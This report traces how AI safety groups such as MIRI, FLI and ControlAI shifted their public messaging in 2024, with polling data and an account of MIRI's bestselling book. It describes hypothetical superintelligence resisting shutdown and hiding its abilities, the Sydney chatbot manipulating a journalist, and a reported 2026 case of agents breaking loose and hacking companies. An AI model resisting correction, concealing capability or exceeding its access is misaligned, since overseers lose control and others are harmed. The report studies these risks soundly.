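# How AI safety organizations changed their public communication when attention fell in 2024

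## The groups that warned about AI and what they had achieved by the end of 2023

AI safety organizations work mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death or damage on a national or global scale through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Some do research, some advise governments and some campaign. Few people outside the field had heard of them before 2023, when their warnings reached front pages, the US Senate and a summit of 28 countries. In 2024 the press and the public paid less attention, and the groups' approaches diverged. Some openly called for a worldwide stop to AI development, and some held street protests. Others worked quietly with officials, campaigned for a state law, or began to describe the danger in terms of national security or everyday harm.

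### Why some researchers expect advanced AI to be dangerous

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out the rules they follow. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its output scores well on a vast stock of examples. Even the company that trained the system largely does not understand what those numbers mean. Developers can therefore test how the system behaves, but they cannot work out from the numbers what it will do in a situation that nobody tested.

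A chatbot that doesn't do what its makers intended is mostly a nuisance. The worry is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Suppose such a system ends up with a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. Switching it off or retraining it would keep it from reaching that goal, so it would have a reason to resist, and if it were much more capable than people, it might succeed. Researchers call the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend "alignment". The outcomes they fear most are human extinction and a permanent loss of human control. The field calls this part of catastrophic risk "existential risk".

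Even without superintelligence, a person might cause a catastrophe by using AI to help build a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Competition probably makes all these risks worse, since a company that slows down to test its systems can fall behind one that does not.

Researchers still disagree about how likely any of this is. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, was among the prominent researchers who thought the fear of extinction far-fetched. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote in its January 2024 strategy update that rushing ahead would very likely lead to extinction. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers expected AI of roughly human-level generality within ten years, though one guessed 52 years.

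### The letter, the statement and the summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute followed within days with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that was the first organized warning to reach a wide public. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and to spend the time agreeing on safety rules under independent oversight. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the demand covered neither AI research in general nor products already on sale.

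By 29 March, the letter had more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also listed Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive. The institute later put the total at over 33,000, although the letter's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. No leading company paused.

A pause of this kind stops the training of more powerful systems until certain conditions are met. A halt would go further and stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, everywhere and with no set end. In a *TIME* article the same month, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something close to a halt, an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. According to MIRI, the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

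On 30 May a second nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, issued a much shorter text. The single sentence in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio also signed this one, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, who like him holds a Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. The heads of the three leading AI companies at the time, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed too, but Meta's leaders did not. The list has since passed 700 names, according to the center's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*.

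The two texts framed the issue differently. The March letter listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control over civilization, and it proposed many policies, from new regulators to liability for harm. The May statement addressed only extinction and proposed no policy. A company head could sign it without agreeing to slow anything down, which may be part of why three did.

Governments responded to the statement within days. The Center for AI Safety's year-end newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023), records that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, replied that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". Reporters asked the White House press secretary about the statement, and the president of the European Commission later quoted it in full in her annual address.

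Sunak's government then held the first international summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The UK Government (2023) announced an agreement among the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), these governments accepted that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident. They attributed the risk to misuse and failures of control, and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

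The signatories committed to very little, however. They promised shared research, national policies that could differ by country, and more summits. The declaration does not use the word "extinction" or mention a pause, and the signatories agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Britain produced firmer results. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body to test AI systems, and that Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science.

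It is hard to say how much of this the groups caused. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) credits the March letter with setting off a global conversation. Before the summit, the institute had published a draft declaration and a list of recommendations, and it was pleased that one of them, a new meeting every six months, was adopted. The Center for AI Safety says it was one of the main technical advisers on the summit's science track. These are the groups' own accounts, written for supporters and donors. ChatGPT would have brought AI to politicians' attention anyway, and MIRI's official history credits ChatGPT's success with starting the wider discussion of extinction. The fairest measure of the groups' influence is probably that they had supplied wording, experts and a list of demands when governments went looking for them.

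### Who the groups were

Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the oldest of these groups, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Yudkowsky then concluded that he had been wrong to expect greater intelligence to come with better morals, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 (MIRI, 2024). For most of its history it addressed people who might do technical research, but in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first.

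The Future of Life Institute has aimed at a wider audience. Its *Our history* dates its founding to May 2014, with a launch event at MIT, where its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, teaches. In 2023 it had 21 staff and spent $16.3 million, including $9.9 million on grantmaking. It lobbied in Brussels and Washington, placed articles in the press and sent a newsletter to 40,000 subscribers. Donors gave only about $625,000 that year. The rest of the money came from an endowment built on a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The institute's *Finances* page shows that its spending had risen to $46.2 million by 2025.

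Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, runs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organization founded in 2022. Public statements were a small part of its work in 2023. It also ran a computing cluster for about 200 safety researchers, taught courses and published technical papers, so its usual audience was scientists and, increasingly, officials.

Three newer groups existed mainly to influence politics. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) announced the Center for AI Policy on 28 August. The center had a team of three and addressed Congress and the federal agencies. It had drafted a bill to create a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware and hold emergency powers to shut down frontier development. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in the spring of 2023, was a network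 of volunteers who demonstrated for a pause. ControlAI, a London campaign group under Andrea Miotti, also began work that year and spoke to politicians and the public. The Future of Life Institute counted ControlAI among the partners it helped to place articles and get interviews.

Much of the field's money came from Open Philanthropy, which advised Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on giving away their fortune. It had funded AI safety since 2015. By the time it took the name Coefficient Giving (2025) on 18 November 2025, it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion to all causes. MIRI had received over $14.7 million from it by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records its first grant to the Center for AI Safety, $5.16 million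 in November 2022. Less than a year later it was winding that support down. Its *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) records $1.87 million for roughly one more year of operations.

### Channels, attention and what could be said

An inside strategy seeks change by advising officials and legislators, mostly out of public view. The October 2023 article *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded AI policy groups that had formed in Washington within months. Most had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and Moskovitz was among their funders. An outside strategy puts public pressure on officials and companies through open letters, protests, advertising or the press. The larger groups used both strategies in 2023. Tegmark's institute gathered signatures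 for an open letter in March, and in October he advised senators at a closed forum.

The risks of the two are different. Advisers need officials who will keep seeing them, and they may tone down what they say to stay welcome. Campaigners need attention, and most of what the groups got in 2023 was earned media, coverage that nobody had paid for and that editors could withdraw at any time. (The Future of Life Institute counted mentions in more than 1,300 articles over six months.)

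How a group reached its audience did not determine what it said. The Center for AI Policy worked inside government offices and made a point of telling the people it met there that extinction was the reason for its proposals. The groups' messages also varied. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute granted $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, partly for "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community" ("xrisk" is short for existential risk).

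Attention also differs from worry. When the Center for AI Safety released its statement, it cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. That poll measured stated concern, which is what people answer once somebody has raised the subject. Salience is how much an issue is on their minds when nobody has raised it. A pollster can get closer to measuring salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem without offering a list. Stated concern can stay high while salience falls sharply, and salience is likely to matter more to a politician, since a voter who worries about AI only when a pollster calls will not choose a candidate because of it.

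The groups tended to measure their success by the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the online announcement of the May statement, gave widening the window as an aim, and by December the Center for AI Safety believed that extinction risk was "firmly" inside it. There is decent evidence for a shift among politicians. At a Senate forum that year, attended by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. But extinction risk had become respectable as a topic, whereas the Overton window concerns policies. No government supported a stop to training, the one drastic policy that the groups had put before a mass audience.

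In January 2024 the groups were in an awkward position. Governments had begun to act and had planned more summits, though in milder language than the groups had used, and the press was moving on. A group that kept talking about extinction might lose the support of officials who had just settled on milder language, but if it adopted that language, the public might never hear the warning again. The groups also differed on timing. The Center for AI Policy wanted to use the energy of 2023 to pass laws at once, and contrasted itself with organizations that were building up influence to use later. MIRI thought that even if policymakers would not yet consider halting large training runs, groundwork laid early could be useful after a future AI disaster had alarmed them.

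## How far attention fell during 2024

Fewer Americans told pollsters that they feared extinction from AI at the end of 2024 than in the spring of 2023, and the difference is too large to be chance. But most of the drop had already happened by March 2024. Support for regulation held, and the share of people who named AI as an extinction risk without prompting did not fall and may have risen. The press probably lost some interest in existential risk, but the evidence for that is much weaker, consisting mostly of the impressions of journalists and AI safety groups.

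### Stated concern about extinction

The best evidence comes from the polling firm YouGov, which repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The possible answers were very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, and not sure. In the first poll, on 3 April 2023, 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46 percent in that poll to 43 percent in November 2023, 39 percent in March 2024 (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) and 36 percent at the end of 2024.

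| Date of poll | Population | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | US adults | 20,810 | 46% | about 1 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | US adult citizens | 1,000 | 46% | about 3 |
| 20 November 2023 | US adults | 1,989 | 43% | about 3 |
| 14–18 March 2024 | US adult citizens | 1,073 | 39% | 3.9 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | US adult citizens | 1,110 | 36% | about 4 |

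YouGov published the margins of error for the three polls of citizens. The other two margins are calculated from the sample sizes, with the same allowance for weighting that YouGov made in March 2024.

The polls do not match perfectly, since two covered all adults and three covered only citizens. In the 3 April 2023 poll, the question also came straight after one about a pause in AI development, which quoted the open letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity" and might have made people more worried. Some readers complained about this, so YouGov ran the poll of 7–11 April as a check. YouGov moved the pause question to the end, surveyed only citizens, and skipped the concern question for the 10 percent who thought it impossible for AI to end the human race. The result was again 46 percent, so a change of population or question order is unlikely to explain the later fall.

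Could it be sampling error? The margin on a difference between two polls is larger than the margin on either: square the two margins, add them and take the square root. For the citizens polled in April 2023 and in December 2024, that gives about 5 points. The fall was 10 points, twice as much. Measured from November 2023 the fall was 7 points, again against a margin of about 5, so it still looks real. (These margins assume random sampling. YouGov draws on a panel of volunteers, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.)

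The timing is less clear. Concern fell by 3 or 4 points between one reading and the next, and no single drop is clearly larger than chance. Seven of the ten points had been lost by mid-March 2024. The further 3-point drop between March and December is within the margin of error, which is more than 5 points, so it may not reflect a real change.

The starting point may also have been unusually high. YouGov asked its question twelve days after the date of the pause letter, when AI was getting heavy news coverage. Without a reading from before the letter, it is hard to tell whether concern fell below its normal level in 2024 or only returned to it. Not everyone who stopped being concerned became dismissive. Between April 2023 and March 2024, the "not sure" group grew from 13 to 16 percent, about as much as either of the two unconcerned groups. Concern then rose to 37 percent in YouGov's March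 2025 poll and 43 percent that June (YouGov 2025).

Americans' opinion of AI in general changed more during 2024 than their fear of extinction did. In March, 42 percent expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 27 percent expected them to be positive. By December the two groups were almost equal, at 34 and 35 percent. The 8-point fall in pessimism was larger than the margin of error. Pessimism had probably not risen by a comparable amount beforehand. YouGov (2024) reported a rise from 35 percent in June 2023 to 42 percent in March 2024, but it appears to have compared answers to two different questions. The June figure came from a question about the overall effects of several technologies, and the March figure for the equivalent question was 36 percent.

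The share of Americans who wanted AI to be more regulated barely changed during 2024, from 67 percent in March to 68 percent in December, but the share who wanted "much more" regulation fell from 41 to 34 percent. An AI safety organization could still truthfully tell a legislator that two thirds of Americans wanted more regulation, but it would have had more trouble showing that they felt strongly about it.

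### How many people named AI without prompting

How concerned people say they are depends partly on how the pollster asks. In its poll of 7–11 April 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race before it mentioned any cause, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. When it asked about specific causes, 46 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race, and 66 percent about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war must also fear extinction. Some people evidently became concerned when the question named a specific cause.

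The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, has surveyed people about those risks without mentioning AI. According to Otto's report for the group, it asked them to list three events, the most probable first, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who listed AI counted as aware of the risk. "Robots" and "computers" also counted, but "technology" did not. The group recruited about 300 American adults, fluent in English, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 7 percent named AI. The share was 12 percent in April 2023 and 15 percent in April 2024.

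The two earlier readings came from experiments on whether news stories change people's minds. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed 350 people in seven groups of 50, and each group then read or watched a different story about AI risk. The awareness figure uses the answers people gave beforehand, so the stories did not affect it.

With samples this small, 15 percent means about 45 people, and the margin of error is about 4 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 7 to 15 percent, but it could explain the rise from 12 to 15 percent, which amounts to about nine more people in every 300. The surveys are therefore good evidence that awareness grew after ChatGPT appeared, but only weak evidence that it kept growing between April 2023 and April 2024. They don't cover the rest of 2024, because the next reading, 24 percent, dates from December 2025 (the Existential Risk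 Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the 2026 figure in its title).

Otto calls the method "rough" and notes that some participants did not take every question seriously. British polling suggests his caution is justified. The Observatory found 19 percent awareness in Britain, according to a list of polls kept by PauseAI. But when Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 1,452 British adults a very similar question between 31 July and 2 August 2024, it estimated that only 9 percent of the public would name AI. Its figure is probably more accurate, because its sample was much larger and was weighted by age, education, vote and other characteristics. The gap between the two British figures is bigger than the rise the Observatory measured in the United States. I would therefore put little weight on any single reading, and more on the change between readings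 that used the same method.

Concern can fall while awareness rises because the two survey questions identify different people. The surveys overlap only from April 2023 to spring 2024, when the share of the public that was concerned fell from 46 to 39 percent and the share naming AI rose from 12 to 15 percent. Suppose everyone who named AI was also concerned about it. Then the share who were concerned when asked, but would not have thought of AI themselves, fell from 34 to 24 percent. On that reading, people who had only loosely absorbed the warnings stopped worrying, while those who had taken them in stayed concerned. The assumption is too simple, since a person can list AI as the third most likely cause of extinction and not worry about it.

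Rethink Priorities found the same difference between prompted and unprompted answers. In 2023, when YouGov offered British people a list of possible causes, about 17 percent picked AI, nearly twice the share who volunteered it in 2024. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may find the idea plausible only once somebody mentions it, or may have thought of it but been afraid of looking silly. Climate change, which 58 percent named, and nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, which 42 percent named, were far ahead of AI either way.

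Even the open question only partly measures salience, because it mentions extinction. Someone who names AI in reply may not have thought about it for months.

### What the press evidence can show

Researchers have measured how often the news covers the dangers of AI, but their measurements don't show what happened in 2024. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) provides a baseline by comparing articles from before and after the chatbot's launch, using software that detects the type of situation a word evokes, such as a warning or being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related situation rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and warnings became up to three times as common. But words like "harm" and "safe" were enough to trigger a match, so the count could include stories about biased hiring software as well as stories about extinction.

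The best figure for coverage of existential risk itself comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The study covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed and classified the harms in each article, and found harms in 16,312 of them. Existential risks, which included loss of control and AI-driven war as well as extinction, appeared in 7.24 percent of those, or under 3 percent of all the articles. About half of the 16,312 covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third covered legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination.

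The 7 percent figure is approximate, because GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders about categories, and paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading almost three quarters of the articles they had selected. More importantly, the researchers pooled all the years, so the figure averages the boom of 2023 with whatever followed and cannot show a trend. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers the same period in six countries but does not show the trend either. Its closest category, which included 20 percent of the US articles, combines extinction with ordinary software failures. Within that category, right-leaning US outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, and left-leaning ones on unreliable systems.

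The groups' own experience suggests a modest decline. Howe wrote in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the media wanted more interviews in 2023 than MIRI could give, and that demand "slackened somewhat" in 2024. MIRI gave no count of requests. It was also busy reorganizing, and a member of its communications team wrote that this was much of the reason MIRI had looked quieter from the outside, so fewer appearances by its staff are poor evidence that the media had lost interest.

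The second intergovernmental AI summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, drew less attention than the first, at Bletchley Park. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that attendance was down and news coverage was "a bit lower". It gives no figures and describes the drop as normal for a "mini summit" held partly online. The hosts had also added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, so safety had to share the coverage with those topics.

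Journalists made the boldest claims. In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) urged readers to listen to AI developers' own warnings that the technology could wipe out humanity. On 16 May, Axios published *Doomers have lost the AI fight* ("doomers" is a nickname, mostly unwelcome, for people who warn of AI catastrophe). The article followed Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI. Axios described him as the last influential leader there known to question Sam Altman's push to release AI quickly. Most of the article is about who controlled the AI companies, and it made a good case on that point. It offered no data for its remark that the public found doom "increasingly far-fetched", and it acknowledged that the doomers still had some footholds in Washington.

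TechCrunch, a technology news site, reached a similar verdict on the whole year in January 2025. Its opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*, says that the industry's "practical and prosperous vision" of AI had drowned out the warnings. Yet Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of the year, was subtitled "AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash". The two writers disagreed about how much alarm there had been, which is a good reason not to treat either verdict as a measurement. Both views are compatible with what Nielsen (2024), who directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, wrote in May: there were plenty of sensational stories about killer robots, but research suggested that industry sources led most AI coverage.

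Some commentators attributed the decline to people's growing familiarity with the flaws of everyday AI tools, others to the industry's money and optimism, and others to a backlash against exaggerated warnings.

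## MIRI turns from research to calling for a worldwide halt, January to May 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to publicity as it was becoming harder to get. In January 2024 it put policy and communication ahead of research, and in May it committed to using plain, alarming words to call for a worldwide halt. It then spent most of the year hiring and drafting, and was quieter in public than it had been in 2023. The results came late, with a book that became a bestseller in September 2025. It is still hard to say whether blunt language persuades officials better than softer language, because most of the evidence comes from MIRI's own accounts of its conversations.

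### Why a research institute gave priority to policy

MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their own research well before 2024. Nate Soares, then chief executive, wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed", and the institute spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Its leaders did not think the rest of the field was doing much better. GPT-4 and its predecessor were then more capable than some staff had expected, which suggested that research had even less time to succeed.

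Until 2023, MIRI put more hope in technical research, despite its slow progress, than in a worldwide agreement to stop building smarter-than-human AI, which seemed even harder to achieve. Malo Bourgon, who had recently succeeded Soares as chief executive, explained in the January 2024 strategy update that the events of 2023 had changed this judgment. People with no technical background had reacted sensibly to Yudkowsky's *TIME* article and interviews, and senators had been willing to discuss extinction. Harlan Stewart, who revived the institute's newsletter that April, wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment and "relatively speaking" more hopeful about agreements between governments.

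Bourgon set three objectives for MIRI: to make an international agreement more likely, to explain the danger to a broad audience, and to keep some research going. The communication was meant to support the policy work. He wrote that such policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

One colleague dissented in a footnote to the update. They thought that research remained MIRI's main strength in the longer run, and that technical arguments aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and the AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. They also doubted that much regulation would pass within one to three years. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter argued that a pause is only useful if somebody uses the extra time, and asked why MIRI would stop funding the research that could be done in it. Another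 reader replied that MIRI still sponsored some research. MIRI had also started a technical governance team, which studies how governments could enforce limits on AI.

### The May 2024 communications strategy

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, explained in the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* how the organization would try to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI still wanted humanity to build smarter-than-human AI one day, once people knew how to do it safely. Other groups hoped to widen the Overton window, but Duleba wanted to "shatter" it. She expected ordinary politics to fail because legislators build coalitions by compromising, and she feared they would weaken any law strong enough to prevent extinction until it no longer could. She thought they would hold firm only if they understood that the technology would kill everyone, "including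 their children".

Because a shutdown was a long way off, MIRI asked governments and AI companies to take the smaller step of building an "off-switch" in the meantime: the laws, technical controls and procedures they would need to stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to. Much of this concerns computing power. Training a frontier system takes very many specialized chips, so governments that can track the chips can find the training runs and stop them. An official could support the off-switch without believing that extinction was likely, so it was the only part of the plan that resembled an ordinary political compromise.

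MIRI most wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. Some of them could not check its claims themselves, so it also wanted to persuade the people they turn to for advice, especially those with national security experience. It did not expect to win over most recognized AI experts and did not think it had to. Its other audience was the general public, because elected officials want to please voters. Duleba planned mostly introductory material for these audiences. She also wanted to keep talking to highly technical readers, partly because they were best able to catch MIRI's mistakes.

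Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and avoid sounding strange, so that she could build credibility. She gave three reasons for refusing. Many other organizations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff, she wrote, agreed with MIRI in private but offered a "watered-down version" in public, which left room for someone to be blunt. She also thought audiences were tired of political maneuvering and could tell when they were being managed. Most important, she thought, MIRI was asking for something drastic, and nobody would do it without hearing the whole case.

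In a briefing on extinction risk, MIRI (2024) compared humanity to crabgrass on the site of a future parking lot, where the builders have nothing against the grass but destroy it anyway. The briefing also warned that a "wait and see" approach is "probably not survivable", because a superintelligent opponent would hide its abilities until it was sure of winning.

Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, such as books and websites, stays useful for years. Wave content, such as interviews and social media posts, responds to the news and is soon forgotten. She pictured a newcomer who hears a MIRI guest on a talk show, looks the institute up, reads its website or a book, and then follows it on social media for regular reminders. A talk show does little good if the interested viewer finds only an outdated website, so she started with rock content, planning a new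 site, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference to accompany the book.

MIRI decided not to organize protests or other grassroots campaigns, which it thought others could do better, although some of its staff joined protests as individuals. It also left demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to other groups. Duleba argued that nobody can safely demonstrate the abilities that worried MIRI most, since by the time an AI system has them it will be too late. MIRI also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous. He was already short of time and energy, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

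### A quiet first year

The communications team began 2024 with two people: Rob Bensinger, who had done most of the work alone since 2014, and Duleba. Stewart joined in February, and two writers, Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe, joined in late April. Howe listed three appearances by Yudkowsky as the highlights of the year's media work: an online panel in June, *PBS NewsHour* in August and a long conversation with the scientist Stephen Wolfram in November. The list for 2023 had included a TED talk, the Senate forum, several widely heard podcasts and the *TIME* article, which had led to a question at a White House press briefing.

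MIRI planned to launch its new website in 2024 but missed its dates. It had trouble with web developers and changed its strategy partway through, but according to Howe the hardest part was the writing. The staff wanted text that a general reader could follow and that was still exact enough to satisfy MIRI, and they abandoned many drafts. They agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but senior staff and the new writers disagreed about how readers think, and each group doubted that the other's approach would work. Senior staff had spent years watching clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments in particular ways, and they wrote to prevent those misunderstandings. The new writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, who might not follow a technical argument at all.

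By spring, Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. Rogero tried services for testing messages quickly, and Duleba held long conversations with people with varying knowledge of AI. These efforts produced hypotheses that still needed testing. At the end of the year, Duleba stepped back from managing the team, and Howe reported that some colleagues were disappointed by how little they had published. He added that they had known from the start that they would spend 2024 building capacity, and that in 2025 they would probably deliberately err in the other direction by publishing sooner and less carefully.

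When MIRI posted a status report at the end of 2024, a reader complained that it contained "barely any details" about its work that year, and asked why anyone should donate to MIRI over another group. A staff member agreed that the post was thin, said that much of the year had gone into "revving up", and thought it reasonable for donors to wait. MIRI could afford the delay because it still had about $16 million in reserve, enough for two years, and expected to have spent $5.6 million in 2024. A group that depended on yearly grants or press attention could hardly have stayed quiet for so long.

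In October 2024 Andrea Miotti of ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. They proposed preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass national laws against it, then create international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states, and only then develop the science of powerful AI that people can control. Within weeks, Miotti also published *The Compendium* with Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi of Conjecture, a London AI safety company. They wrote it for readers without a technical background, argued that AI companies' race toward superintelligence was leading toward human extinction, and urged readers to speak out and help stop it.

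Miotti and his co-authors were as blunt as MIRI about extinction, but their demand included a number of years and an order of steps, which gives legislators more detail to act on. Miotti has kept to this position. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

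MIRI's main project was the short book Duleba had planned. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, after more than a year of work. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares called the book "our big push to get the world onto a different track".

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the claim in the title. They start from the usual worry that a superintelligence would end up with goals its makers did not intend, and add that people could not learn to control it by trial and error because the first serious failure would kill everyone. They therefore want governments to stop the race to build it. One of their proposals would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, at a time when companies were training frontier systems on tens of thousands.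 MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty alongside the book.

The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These positions rank it against other books in a given week and do not show how many copies it sold. MIRI (2025) reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in, as the authors had expected. Interviews probably reached many more people than the book did. MIRI counted millions of views for the authors' appearances, which included Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's podcasts.

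Its endorsements suggest that Duleba's plan to court national security advisers had some success. Fiona Hill and R.P. Eddy, both formerly of the White House National Security Council, praised it, as did Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and celebrities as far apart politically as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction but thought its proposals deserved serious consideration.

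Reviewers were divided, and some of the harshest were themselves worried about superintelligence. Clara Collier, who says she seriously worries about it, found the book incoherent in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*. Her main complaint was that the book's certainty depends on AI jumping suddenly from below human level to far above it, an assumption she thought it barely defended. A sudden jump would give people only one chance to control AI, whereas gradual improvement would let them study weaker systems, catch them misbehaving and correct their methods. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier draft of her review that his arguments do not depend on a sudden jump.

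She also thought that the book used evidence selectively. It cites the way developers grow AI systems as a reason to expect alien goals, but Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. It describes "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a journalist and tried to break up his marriage, without mentioning that developers had since made such outbursts very rare. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by three founders of the AI company Mechanize (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), made the related criticism that the book lacked evidence. Kraus (2025) was less dismissive in his review for the legal publication *Lawfare*, titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

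*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), written for the book's first anniversary, recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and started hacking other companies in July. Collier's critics can fairly say that misbehavior on this scale was no longer rare. But the agents were well short of superintelligence, people found out what they had done, and researchers could study them afterwards, which is roughly what those who expect gradual progress had predicted. I think the incidents make loss of control look more likely but are weak evidence about whether humanity gets only one try.

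In December 2025, MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, but it saw promising signs. Several members of Congress had told its staff that the book had influenced their thinking, and conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year before. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised a little over half of its $6 million goal, with $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money. When readers asked for evidence that future projects would work, a MIRI staff member answered that, apart from the book, its earlier work was too different from the planned work to be much of a guide.

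### MIRI's course in 2026

By late 2025, after the book, MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time staff. It planned to produce less new material, react faster to the news and help other people explain the danger to their own audiences. The clearest result is AI StopWatch, a news and commentary service that MIRI's writers update daily. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI told supporters that the service would cover jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction, in the hope that people who came for those other subjects would be "more inclined to engage" with extinction.

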